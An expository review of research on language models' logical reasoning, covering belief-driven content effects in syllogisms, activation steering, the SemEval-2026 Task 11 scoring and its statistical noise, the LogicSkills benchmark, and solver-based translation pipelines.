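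The validity and truth vectors may be similar only because calling something "valid" or "true" is a way of agreeing with it. The researchers compared the validity vector with vectors for two other either-or judgments, whether a request is harmful and which of two terms is broader, and found little similarity. Neither judgment involves agreeing with a statement, so a judgment such as whether a sentence is grammatical would have been a better comparison. The link between the vectors' similarity and the content effect is harder to explain in terms of agreement, which makes it better evidence that the models confuse validity with truth.

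Even so, the similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it was about the same when the models reasoned step by step, while the content effect was much smaller. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest studying how the activations develop while a model writes out its reasoning.

### Steering the answer

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. It can be switched on and off because it leaves the model itself unaltered. To weaken the content effect, the same researchers subtracted the average activations during the plausibility task from those during the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-32B this reduced the content effect from 34.8 to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Belief can't have caused many of the remaining errors. In Qwen3-14B the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 and accuracy rose from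 86.5% to 96.7%. That last figure matches the model's step-by-step accuracy to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) computed a steering vector by taking a model's average activations when it judged validity correctly and subtracting the average when it judged wrongly. They tried adding and subtracting this vector at different strengths. At the best setting, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 58.2% to 73.6% and its content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell slightly, from 85.0% to 83.3%, and its content effect fell from 8.5 to 1.9. No setting improved Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B.

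Their measure of the content effect makes these results hard to interpret. Half of it is the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments, and the other half is the difference between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible. On a balanced test, a model that accepted exactly the plausible conclusions would score 50, and so would a model that always answered "invalid". Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy was not far above guessing, so it could have been doing either. Steering generally made the models better on valid arguments in one direction and on invalid arguments in the other, but a vector that simply made the answer "valid" more or less likely would have the same effect. The content effect has since become the basis of a shared task, SemEval-2026 Task 11.

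For the two models that didn't respond, Valentino and colleagues developed a method called K-CAST. It compares the activations for a new syllogism with those for stored examples that people have labelled valid or invalid. If most of the nearest examples are valid, it steers the model in the direction that helps with valid arguments, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. But because the method decides whether the argument is valid before pushing the model towards that answer, much of the improvement may come from the lookup. The result suggests that the model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully use.

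Steering had mixed effects on ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises. It should have helped there too if it had made the models reason better from form alone. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen2.5 7B from 53.6% to 56.4%, but these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing true or false. Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. Steering also made all three models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

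### Steering in ten languages

If a model represents logical form separately from any particular language, steering based on English should also work in other languages. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) found that it did, with accuracy gains of up to 36%. Some of the same researchers then tried a more elaborate method in English and nine other languages in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026).

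The researchers paired each English syllogism with an abstract version, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They trained small networks to predict a model's activations for an abstract version from its activations for the version in words. The model then processes each new syllogism twice. The networks predict the abstract activations after the first pass, and the program blends them into the model's middle layers during the second.

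The score is accuracy × (1 − d), where d is the difference in accuracy between items on which logic and belief agree and items on which they conflict. Poddar and colleagues used the same difference, but here every kind of item is equally common, so a preference for one answer doesn't produce a difference. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50. The table shows averages for six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

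| Language | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

In English, steering did about as well as fine-tuning (95.9) and much better than step-by-step prompting (72.0). All six models ended up between 95 and 98, although they had started between 30 and 79. The small networks were probably identifying many of the valid arguments themselves, since it would be surprising if such different models reasoned equally well once the content was removed. Their training rewarded them for matching abstract arguments with the same validity and penalised them for resembling ones with the opposite validity, so they could learn to recognise valid arguments and pass on the answer. The syllogisms had only 24 forms, and the researchers don't report keeping any of them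 out of the training. Testing the networks on unfamiliar forms would show whether they had learned to remove the content or only to recognise the forms.

On either explanation, a network trained only on English activations can work in French only if the model represents French and English syllogisms in similar ways. This seems to hold much less for the last group of languages, where Mistral-7B rose only from 47.6 to 53.0, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. The models may read Bengali, Swahili and Telugu too poorly for their activations to represent the logical form. GPT-4o's translations of the test sentences may also contain errors, although the researchers checked them by translating back.

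*Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduced the content effect without editing the model's activations. The model first works out the logical form of the premises, then applies it to the argument to judge whether the conclusion follows. Accuracy improved both in large models that only received instructions and in smaller ones that the researchers trained. Because the model writes the form down, a person can compare it with the original sentences to see whether a wrong answer began with a misreading.

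## A shared task scored on content effect (SemEval-2026 Task 11)

In January 2026, research teams competed in SemEval-2026 Task 11 to build systems that judge syllogisms by their logical form, whatever the subject. SemEval is a long-running series of shared tasks, in which every team works on the same problem with the same data. Valentino and several colleagues organised Task 11 and based part of the score on the content effect, using the definition from their steering experiments.

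SemEval provided training data in English only and set four subtasks. Two tested systems in English and the other two in twelve languages, from German to Telugu. In subtasks 2 and 4, systems also had to pick out the relevant premises from a longer list. In one item, the conclusion that circles are not triangles follows from "no circles are three-sided figures" and "all triangles are three-sided figures". The list also includes irrelevant sentences about isosceles, scalene and equilateral triangles.

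The last two columns give figures from *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) and *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), papers by two teams that entered all four subtasks.

| Subtask | Languages | Irrelevant premises | Entries ranked | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | 35 | 100 |
| 2 | English | Yes | 14 | 100 |
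| 3 | Twelve | No | 13 | 100 |
| 4 | Twelve | Yes | 15 | 97.18 |

In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. This paraphrase is plainer than the original, which says that canines fall "under the category of mammals". Other items use phrases such as "a portion of" or "without exception" where a textbook would use "some" or "all". The test therefore still depends on reading comprehension, although each argument is only three sentences long.

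### From four accuracies to one score

Suppose a system has these accuracies on the four groups of items:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98% | 94% |
| Invalid | 92% | 96% |

The organisers call the two halves of their measure the cross-plausibility and intra-plausibility content effects. The first is the average of the differences in the table's rows, which are 4 and 4 points, so it is 4. The second is the average of the differences in the columns, which are 6 and 2, so it is also 4. The total content effect (CE) is the mean of these two averages, again 4. The differences are absolute values, so a system that was more accurate where belief and logic conflict would be penalised as much as one that was more accurate where they agree.

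The combined score for subtasks 1 and 3 is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

and in subtasks 2 and 4, the average of accuracy and the F1 score for choosing premises replaces accuracy. In subtask 1, Kartáč and colleagues had an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21. The natural logarithm of 4.21 is about 1.44, so their score was 95.29 / 2.44, or about 39. With the same accuracy and no content effect, they would have scored 95.29. A content effect of only 1.72 points is enough to halve a score.

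### Looking up the answer

At least nine teams scored 100 on subtask 1, some of them by using a table for the inference. With the premises in a standard order, the four types of statement can combine in 64 ways, and the three groups of things can fill the premises in four arrangements. This makes 256 forms, of which 24 are valid, so a program that knows an argument's form can look up whether it is valid.

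Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument as three short sentences about A, B and C. A program then identified the argument's form and checked it against a table of the 24 valid forms. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) combined text patterns with a language model to extract the form, used the same kind of table, and also scored 100.

These scores provide evidence about how well a language model reads, but little about whether it can reason. The model had to recognise the three groups under different wordings and decide what phrases such as "a portion of" mean. The verdict was then looked up in the table, so the model never had to decide what follows.

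The verdicts test reading more strictly on valid arguments than on invalid ones. Since 232 of the 256 forms are invalid, a misread argument will usually come out invalid, which makes the verdict wrong only if the original was valid. Muhamad and colleagues explain their method with an example in which the rewriting is plainly wrong. The original argument says that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and any animal that does so is a feline, so all cats are animals. In the rewritten version, all felines are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are felines. The rewriting drops the premise about mice and changes the conclusion, but both arguments are invalid, so the table would still give the right answer. The perfect score on the valid half of the test is therefore the more impressive part of the result.

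Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, measured this imbalance. They had language models extract the form of each argument and passed it to the solver Z3. On the training data, this method correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid arguments but only 52.2% of the valid ones. In one valid argument, the extraction turned the premise that there are no humans who are not made of glass into "no humans are made of glass", which made the argument invalid.

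A small model can also reach 100 without a separate table. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained mDeBERTa, a model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of them generated by a program. The generated syllogisms covered all 256 forms, with real nouns, gibberish and symbols. Six versions of the classifier scored 100 on subtask 1, including one with no special measures against content effects. A classifier that has seen examples of every form with its answer may have learned something equivalent to the table. Recognising the forms in other people's sentences is still an achievement, but it isn't evidence that the classifier can work out unfamiliar arguments.

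### Systems that left more to the model

Other teams tried to make the model itself less sensitive to content. Li, Yang and colleagues (*dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders in place of real things. Akl, Gandon and colleagues (*SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026) trained small models on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation, and their best scored 27.80. Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (*AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026) used structured prompts and distillation (training a model on the output of another). Kartáč and colleagues instead had a small model, Qwen3 4B, translate each sentence into a formula, then used the solver Prover9 to check validity.

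The table compares some of these systems on subtask 1. The figures for the five voting models come from tests on the training data.

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with a lookup table | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| mDeBERTa, trained on generated syllogisms | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.43 | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with placeholders | 96.34 | 2.15 | 44.86 |
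| Five voting models, with Z3 for close votes | 94.3 | 2.85 | 41.88 |
| Qwen3 4B with Prover9 | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39.08 |

The fifth row shows the system Akinfaderin and Diallo built after finding that Z3 alone was unreliable. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on each argument, and the system used Z3's answer only when the vote was three to two, which happened on 76 of the 960 training items. Z3's answer differed from the majority's on 30 of these and was correct on 19 of those 30. Compared with voting alone, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%, the content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85, and the score rose from 39.12 to 41.88. The scores varied by about six points between the five parts of the data, so the gain of 2.76 is small by comparison.

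Akinfaderin and Diallo's accuracies for the four groups suggest that the solver mainly corrected a tendency to accept too many arguments, which the total content effect also counts. With the solver, the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments fell from 4.9 to 0.7 points, while the average difference between believable and unbelievable arguments rose slightly, from 0.9 to 1.4. Akinfaderin and Diallo instead suggest that a close vote is a sign that believable content has misled some of the models, and that the solver corrects this.

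### One error or four

Just below the perfect scores on the subtask 1 leaderboard, one system ranks above two more accurate ones. It scored 95.81 with an accuracy of 97.91%, while the other two scored 57.68 with an accuracy of 99.48%. The test had only 191 items, so the first system made four errors and the other two made one each.

The first system's four errors must have fallen one in each group, because only then would the accuracies be almost equal and the content effect almost zero. A single error makes one group worse than the others. In a group of 47, it lowers accuracy by 2.13 points and produces a total content effect of half that, 1.06, which lowers the combined score by 42 points. If the first system's four errors had all been in one group, it would have scored about 37. Four random errors would land one in each group only about 9% of the time, so its high score was mostly luck.

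Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large this problem is in general. They considered an unbiased system, one with the same probability *a* of answering correctly in every group. In a group of *N* items, its measured accuracy varies around 100*a* with a standard deviation of

100 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *N*)

The difference between two groups averages zero, but its standard deviation is √2 times as large. Since the content effect ignores the sign of the differences, they can't cancel out. For a normal distribution around zero, the average size of a value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the expected content effect is

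200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

With about 48 items in each group and an accuracy of 98%, this comes to 2.3. An unbiased system would then typically score about 45, less than half a perfect system's score.

By the same formula, even without any bias, we would expect content effects of about 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash alone (2.13 was measured), 3.1 for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (2.15 measured) and 3.5 for the system with Prover9 (3.21 measured). Muhamad and colleagues conclude that their method substantially reduces content effects, but in English, where Gemini alone had made three or four errors, there was no clear content effect to reduce.

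Kartáč and colleagues also simulated many unbiased systems with different accuracies and compared them with the real submissions to subtask 1. Only four submissions had a larger content effect than 95% of comparable simulated systems. The ranking among accurate systems therefore depended heavily on which few questions each happened to get wrong. The other submissions may still have had belief bias, since a test this small could easily miss a difference of a few points.

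Their own result in subtask 4 is an example. They came fourth, with an accuracy of 84.9%, an F1 of 83.42 and a content effect of 1.37. Muhamad and colleagues had a higher accuracy (91.15%) and F1 (98.31), but came fifth because their content effect was 2.19. The expected content effect of an unbiased system as accurate as the fourth-place system is nearly 6.

A larger test would help, but only partly. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy would need about 1,000 items in each group for its expected content effect to fall to 0.5, and it would still score only about 70. Kartáč and colleagues found that even with 1,000 items in total, a perfect system loses more than 15 points if one of its answers is changed from right to wrong. The score drops fastest when the content effect is near zero, as it is for the best systems. Reporting accuracy for the four groups separately, with margins of error,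 would avoid the problem.

The noise also affects what teams concluded about their methods. Shaikh and colleagues argue from their results on subtask 3 that training on gibberish and symbols made their classifiers better at ignoring content. In one of their comparisons, the version trained with symbols scored higher than the version trained without them (57.74 against 57.31), even though it made two errors and the other version made only one.

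Li, Yang and colleagues report that a commercial model's score rose from 57.68 to 100 when their fine-tuned Qwen corrected its only error. The fine-tuned model made seven errors on its own. If the same fine-tuned model made the correction, it disagreed with the commercial model on eight items and was right on only one. The result therefore depends on how the team chose which answer to change.

### Disagreements with the answer key

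The answer key has to be right when a few errors decide the ranking. Kartáč and colleagues looked at every item on which their system disagreed with the key, in the test and in the first 500 training items, which they had set aside to check the system.

| Cause of the disagreement | 500 training items | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 10 | 0 |
| Ambiguous wording or an unusual form | 9 | 6 |
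| Wrong formula from the model | 2 | 4 |

One of the wrong answers in the key is for an argument that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so "there are no birds that are not flightless". The conclusion means that all birds are flightless, which follows from the premises, but the key labels the argument "invalid". The organisers seem to have corrected such items in the test. The training data could contain more wrong answers, because this check finds one only where the system disagreed with the key.

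Five of the ambiguous training items start with "It is not true that any". One has the premises that it is not true that any flower is a plant and that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion that some roses are not plants. The organisers take the first premise to mean that no flower is a plant, so the conclusion follows. The system took it to mean that not every flower is a plant, so the conclusion does not follow, because the flowers that are not plants may not include any roses. English allows both readings. "Any flower is a plant" means that every flower is a plant, so denying it can mean that not every flower is. But "any" after a negation often means "even one", as in "I didn't see any flowers", which gives the organisers' reading.

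The answer key marks three other training items "invalid" because the argument isn't a proper syllogism. In one, the premises are that no birds are fish and every bird is an animal, and the conclusion is that some animals are birds. The task follows Aristotle's logic, in which "every bird is an animal" implies that there are birds (an assumption called existential import), so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The argument is valid in the ordinary sense, but it isn't one of the 24 forms, because birds appear in both premises and in the conclusion.

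Gemini 3 Flash was marked wrong on an argument of this kind, in which no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. Muhamad and colleagues present its answer, "valid", as an example of plausibility bias. But the answer is correct under the task's assumption, and a model that ignored plausibility could have given it. The lookup table agreed with the answer key because both accept only the standard forms.

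Solvers such as Z3 and Prover9 don't make Aristotle's assumption unless someone adds it, so they treat "all unicorns are white" as true if there are no unicorns. Akinfaderin and Diallo inspected seven training items whose validity depends on the assumption and found that the answer key marks all of them "valid". They therefore added to Z3 the assumption that the subject of every "all" or "no" statement exists. This isn't always enough. In one item, the premises are that all roses are flowers and no flower is a tree, and the conclusion is that some trees are not roses. The conclusion requires that trees exist, but neither premise has trees as its subject. Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute all 11 of Z3's wrong overrides, including this one, to extraction errors, but Z3 would have rejected this argument even with a perfect extraction.

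Translation added further mismatches in the subtasks with several languages. In French, "dog" and "canine" were both translated as *chien*, so one premise became "every dog is a dog". A Spanish item has the premises that not every *llave* is an object and that every *llave inglesa* is a tool, and it concludes that some tools are not objects. *Llave* can mean a key or any kind of wrench, while a *llave inglesa* is an adjustable wrench, so the *llaves* that are not objects may all be of other kinds, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Gemini 3 Flash rejected the conclusion and was marked wrong because the answer key has "valid". Muhamad and colleagues think Gemini misread "not every" as "no", but that would have made the conclusion easier to accept.

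## Translation and inference scored separately (LogicSkills and solver pipelines)

Some of the best systems in the shared task used a table for the inference, so their scores reflected only how well a language model could read the text. A benchmark can also measure inference by testing it in a separate task, as LogicSkills does.

### From a sentence to a checked formula

The translation prompt in LogicSkills gives the example "Every linguist admires Charlie". It comes with a key, in which L means "is a linguist", R means "admires" and c stands for Charlie. The translation is

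∀x(Lx → Rxc)

or "for every x, if x is a linguist, then x admires Charlie". This is a formula of first-order logic, which adds ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") to the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not".

A model might instead write ¬∃x(Lx ∧ ¬Rxc), or "there is no x who is a linguist and does not admire Charlie". This means the same thing, but a symbol-by-symbol comparison of the two formulas would reject it. LogicSkills therefore uses the solver Z3 to look for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. None exists here, so the answer counts as correct.

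Now suppose the model writes ∀x(Lx ∧ Rxc), with "and" in place of "if". Z3 can distinguish this from the correct formula by finding a world that contains only Charlie, who is not a linguist. The correct formula is true in that world because there are no linguists in it, while the model's formula is false because it means that everyone is a linguist who admires Charlie.

Z3 checks inferences in much the same way. If one premise is that Ada is a linguist and the conclusion is that she admires Charlie, Z3 searches for a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none, so the argument is valid. Such a situation, called a countermodel, would prove the argument invalid.

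### Three tasks in LogicSkills

Rabern and colleagues test whether models can translate sentences into formulas, judge validity and construct countermodels. A program generates each sentence in their 1,500 problems together with its formula. The sentences appear in English and in nonsense words borrowed from Lewis Carroll, so "A human chased a donkey that chased it" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it".

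There are 600 translation problems and 600 validity problems, and half of each set uses made-up words. A validity problem has several premises and six possible conclusions, and the model has to pick the conclusions that follow. In one problem, Zindle or Bungo will whiffle, and only toves will whiffle. It follows that at least one tove will whiffle, but not that every tove will or that Zindle will.

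In the other 300 problems, the language model is given an invalid argument in formulas and must produce a countermodel with three objects. A simpler example in the paper uses two. The premises are that every F is G and that *a* is G, and the conclusion is that *a* is F. If object 0 is both F and G, object 1 is only G, and *a* is object 1, the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the ten models, from the October 2026 version of the paper. Rabern and colleagues class only Qwen3-32B and o3 as reasoning models.

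| Model | Validity, English | Validity, nonce | Translation, English | Translation, nonce | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 46 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 84 | 69 | 66 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 87 | 72 | 74 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 96 | 79 | 76 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 96 | 76 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 95 | 85 | 82 | 89 |
| o3 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
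| Average of all ten | 83.0 | 84.4 | 70.7 | 69.2 | 33 |

The conventional models were far worse at constructing countermodels than at judging validity. Their translation scores usually fell between the two, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 80% on both validity and translation, and DeepSeek's chat model did slightly better on translation than on validity.

### Do high validity scores come from surface patterns?

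Rabern and colleagues suggested in their first abstract, from February 2026, that models were judging validity by surface patterns. They dropped this suggestion from the October abstract, and now argue more cautiously that conventional models may judge validity correctly without reliably translating the premises or constructing countermodels.

The wrong conclusions mention the same things as the right one and are often the same type of sentence, so choosing the conclusion that shares the most words with the premises would not work well. The options may still contain other clues. For example, the six options about the toves include "Zindle and Bungo will whiffle" and "Zindle will whiffle". The first implies the second, so if only one option is correct, it can't be the first. In general, weak statements such as "A tove will whiffle" are more likely to follow than strong ones. Testing models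 without the passage would show how much such clues help, but Rabern and colleagues don't report such a test.

The nonce words remove knowledge of the world but keep the grammar and function words, so they don't rule out patterns in the use of "every" and "only". There was also little knowledge to remove, because the English sentences are about donkeys that kick monkeys and whether Hazel is happy, and nobody has strong beliefs about those. The similar averages therefore don't conflict with the content effects in syllogisms about whales and cigarettes.

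Differences between the tasks could also explain the uneven scores. Only the translation prompt forbids any explanation, so the conventional models had to write the formula immediately, while the reasoning models could think first. Format also caused errors. Of the 6,000 translations by the ten models, 1,803 were wrong, and about half of those had structural faults such as bad brackets or a predicate with the wrong number of arguments. If the translations with these faults had otherwise been right, the average translation score would have been 85% instead of 70%, about level with validity. This is the most that format could explain, since some of the faults may come from misunderstanding the sentence.

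Neither explanation accounts as well for the low scores on countermodels. The prompt let every model reason in writing, and only 27.1% of the wrong answers were incomplete or malformed. Counting all of those as correct would raise the average score from 33% to 51%. Most of the other wrong answers were well-formed but described a world in which some premise was false.

Constructing a countermodel may be much more work than rejecting a conclusion. One problem in the paper has seven premises and the conclusion that *c* is M. Two facts from the premises are enough to rule this out: *c* stands in a certain relation to itself, and no M stands in that relation to any M. But the countermodel has to define nine symbols and make all seven premises true at once. A language model could be good at rejecting conclusions and bad at constructing countermodels without using any shortcut.

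One result does support a link between the two tasks. In 58.4% of the wrong validity answers, the model chose the correct conclusion but also chose others that didn't follow. One would expect this error from models that can't find countermodels.

Comparing the same model with and without thinking would be more informative than comparing different models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B can both run either way. Results from people would also help. In Daily Nous' *Human vs. AI in Logic Tasks*, Rabern asks logic instructors to recruit students for the same three tasks. If the students are also good at validity and poor at countermodels, the models' uneven scores will be much less surprising.

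### Training the parts

Rabern and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 100,000 translation problems, 100,000 countermodel problems, or both, and tested it on 300 English problems of each kind.

| Training | Translation | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Translation | 95.0% | – | 39.7% |
| Countermodels | 4.3% | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| Both | 95.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

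The model learned to translate almost perfectly, but its judgments of validity hardly changed. The drop to 21.3% after both kinds of training came mostly from more answers that chose no conclusion, rather than from worse reasoning. The original model chose a conclusion in 97.3% of its answers, and the trained model in only 61.0%. The trained model's other answers copied out the options or ran on in numbered steps without reaching a choice. When the models did choose, they were right about equally often (37.7% for the original and 35.0% for the trained model).

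So a model can have the ability to translate a sentence but not use it when answering a question in English. The experiment doesn't show that translation is useless for judging validity, because the model was neither trained nor prompted to translate first. The experiment also covers only one small model, whose countermodels were still wrong three times out of four.

### Handing the inference to a solver

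In a solver pipeline, the model translates the whole problem and a solver works out the answer. In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a model translated the premises and conclusion into formulas, and the solver Prover9 returned "true", "false" or "uncertain". This was repeated ten times per problem, and the most common answer was used. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, the small model StarCoder+ scored 56.0% with the solver and 41.8% when it reasoned step by step in English. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the solver and 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. On ProofWriter, which uses short, regular sentences generated by a program, GPT-4 reached 98.3% with the solver, 26 points more than with step-by-step reasoning.

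A solver can't supply facts that the model leaves out of its translation, even ones a human reader would fill in without noticing. One FOLIO problem has the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the premise that Harry read the book *Walden*. The model's formulas didn't include the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't derive that he gained knowledge. In another problem, the model turned the description of Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician, so Prover9 couldn't derive that he was German.

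*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) matched the solver to the type of problem and sent any error message back to the model to correct its formulas. This improved on step-by-step reasoning by an average of 18.4% over five datasets. But a solver gives an error message only when it can't run the formulas. It can run formulas that use NaziGermanPolitician, so error messages help the model correct notation more than meaning. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) still describes translation quality as the bottleneck in many pipelines.

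The benefit of a solver pipeline also depends on how hard the inference is. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that solvers helped with problems that require much trial and error, while step-by-step reasoning was better for short deductions and for problems that leave something unstated. A low pipeline score may therefore only mean that the problem relied on common sense, although a high score is good evidence of accurate translation.

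### A model as judge of its own formulas

One can test what the solver contributes by having the model judge its own formulas instead of passing them to the solver. Olausson and colleagues tried this and found no benefit over asking for the answer directly. Kartáč and colleagues made the same comparison with Qwen3 4B on 500 training items from the shared task.

| What the model did | Who judged validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
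|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into formulas | Prover9 | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Translated directly into Prover9's notation | Prover9 | 86.0% | 12.2 |
| Translated into formulas | The model | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Read the English syllogism | The model | 84.2% | 14.7 |

In the first row, the model wrote its formulas in LaTeX, a notation common in mathematical texts, and a program converted them into Prover9's notation. When the model had to write Prover9's notation itself, 18% of the formulas had syntax errors. These errors lowered accuracy by ten points, although the logic was no harder. A pipeline's score therefore depends on the notation as well as on how well the model reads the text.

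Kartáč and colleagues conclude from the third row that models of this size translate well but reason badly. The claim about translation is convincing, but the claim about reasoning is less so, because the model and the solver may have followed different rules. The task assumes that the things in an "all" statement exist, and they used a program to add this assumption for Prover9. The model's prompt describes an argument with two premises in first-order logic and doesn't mention the assumption. Without it, 9 of the 24 forms counted as valid are invalid.

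A judge that applied first-order logic perfectly would reject those nine forms and get everything else right. If the 24 forms were equally common and half of the items were valid, its accuracy would be 81% and its content effect 18.8, since the measure also counts differences between valid and invalid items. The model's figures are very close, at 79.2% and 20.2. The real mix of forms may be different, so the match could be a coincidence, but the model may have reasoned much better than its score suggests. This would also explain why it did worse with formulas than with English. Someone who reads "all roses are flowers" normally assumes that there are roses, while ∀x(rose(x) → flower(x)) is more likely to be read without that assumption. Adding the missing assumption to the prompt would show whether this explanation is right.

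The formulas also still contained the subject matter, because the translation prompt specified that each predicate be a word. For example, "all canines are mammals" becomes ∀x(canine(x) → mammal(x)). Prover9 treats "canine" as an arbitrary label, but a language model's answer can be influenced by its knowledge of dogs, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the names.

Names can also cause errors when a model puts meaning into them, because the solver doesn't interpret names. In one of the pipeline's few clear errors, Qwen3 translated "not composed of computers" as noncomputer(x) instead of ¬computer(x). Prover9 treated "computer" and "noncomputer" as unrelated predicates, so it failed to prove the inference.

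Replacing the names with letters before the model judges the formulas would show how much the names matter, but Kartáč and colleagues didn't try this. *ALBI* (2026) reports a similar test on a different task, in which models had to find a logical rule that fits some examples and could revise it after each failed attempt. When meaningless names replaced ordinary ones, three models, including GPT 5.4 Pro, still solved every problem but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many attempts, so the ordinary names had been helping them.

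### How to score a translation

Published estimates of how well models translate text into logic differ widely. For GPT-4, the FOLIO study gives about 52% without examples, while the MALLS study gives about 80%. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that both scoring methods are faulty.

In FOLIO's test, a model translates a whole story and a conclusion into formulas, and a solver uses them to label the conclusion true, false or unknown. The score depends on whether that label is correct, so one wrong formula can lower it as much as ten. MALLS compares single formulas, but it uses a truth table that ignores ∀ and ∃. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every country located in EU is an EU country". If the reference formula has separate predicates for "country" and "in the EU", a model that reasonably combines them into one loses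 an eighth of the mark. A model whose only error is replacing "every" with "some" gets full marks.

The reference formulas in MALLS have problems too. The MALLS annotator guidelines accept ∃x(Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". That formula is true whenever the world contains anything that isn't a turtle.

Brunello and colleagues propose separating the choice of predicates from the translation. They give the model a list of predicates with their meanings, as LogicSkills does with its key, and use Z3 to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference formula. NaziGermanPolitician would count as a failure in choosing predicates. They leave testing that step to future work, so their scores cover only part of what a pipeline has to do.

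They add two tasks meant to show whether a model understands the formulas. In the first, the model sees a sentence and up to nine formulas and chooses the formula closest in meaning. Each wrong formula differs from the right one by a single change, such as "or" for "and". In the second, the model ranks seven formulas by closeness to the sentence. The right formula and an equivalent one should come first, and two versions of its negation last. A random ranking has a 1 in 210 chance of meeting these conditions.

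The sentences come from FOLIO (1,565) and from logic course exercises that have never been public (159). The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the course exercises first and FOLIO second.

| Model | Translating | Choosing a formula | Ranking formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94 / 80 | 100 / 95 | 89 / 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 / 73 | 88 / 89 | 32 / 44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 / 72 | 96 / 92 | 46 / 57 |
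| Qwen3-30B | 85 / 74 | 98 / 94 | 57 / 66 |

The FOLIO scores are too low because some of the dataset's reference formulas are wrong. Brunello and colleagues inspected 302 sentences for which both OpenAI models' answers were always marked wrong, and found errors in 93 of the reference formulas. One of the faulty references translates "Some musicians love music" with "if" where it needs "and", so o3-mini's correct formula was marked wrong.

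Brunello and colleagues conclude that the models, and o3-mini in particular, genuinely grasp the logic of sentences. The translation scores are good evidence for this, especially on the unpublished exercises, which the models are unlikely to have memorised. The choosing task is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could find the right formula by comparing the options without reading the sentence. Every wrong formula is one change away from the right one, and usually two changes away from the other wrong ones.

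The ranking task has a different weakness. The negation of "all musicians love music" is "not all musicians love music", which the model has to place last. One of the other formulas might mean "no musicians love music", which many people would consider even further from the original. Some of the low ranking scores may therefore come from a different idea of closeness, but it is harder to explain o3-mini's high scores this way.

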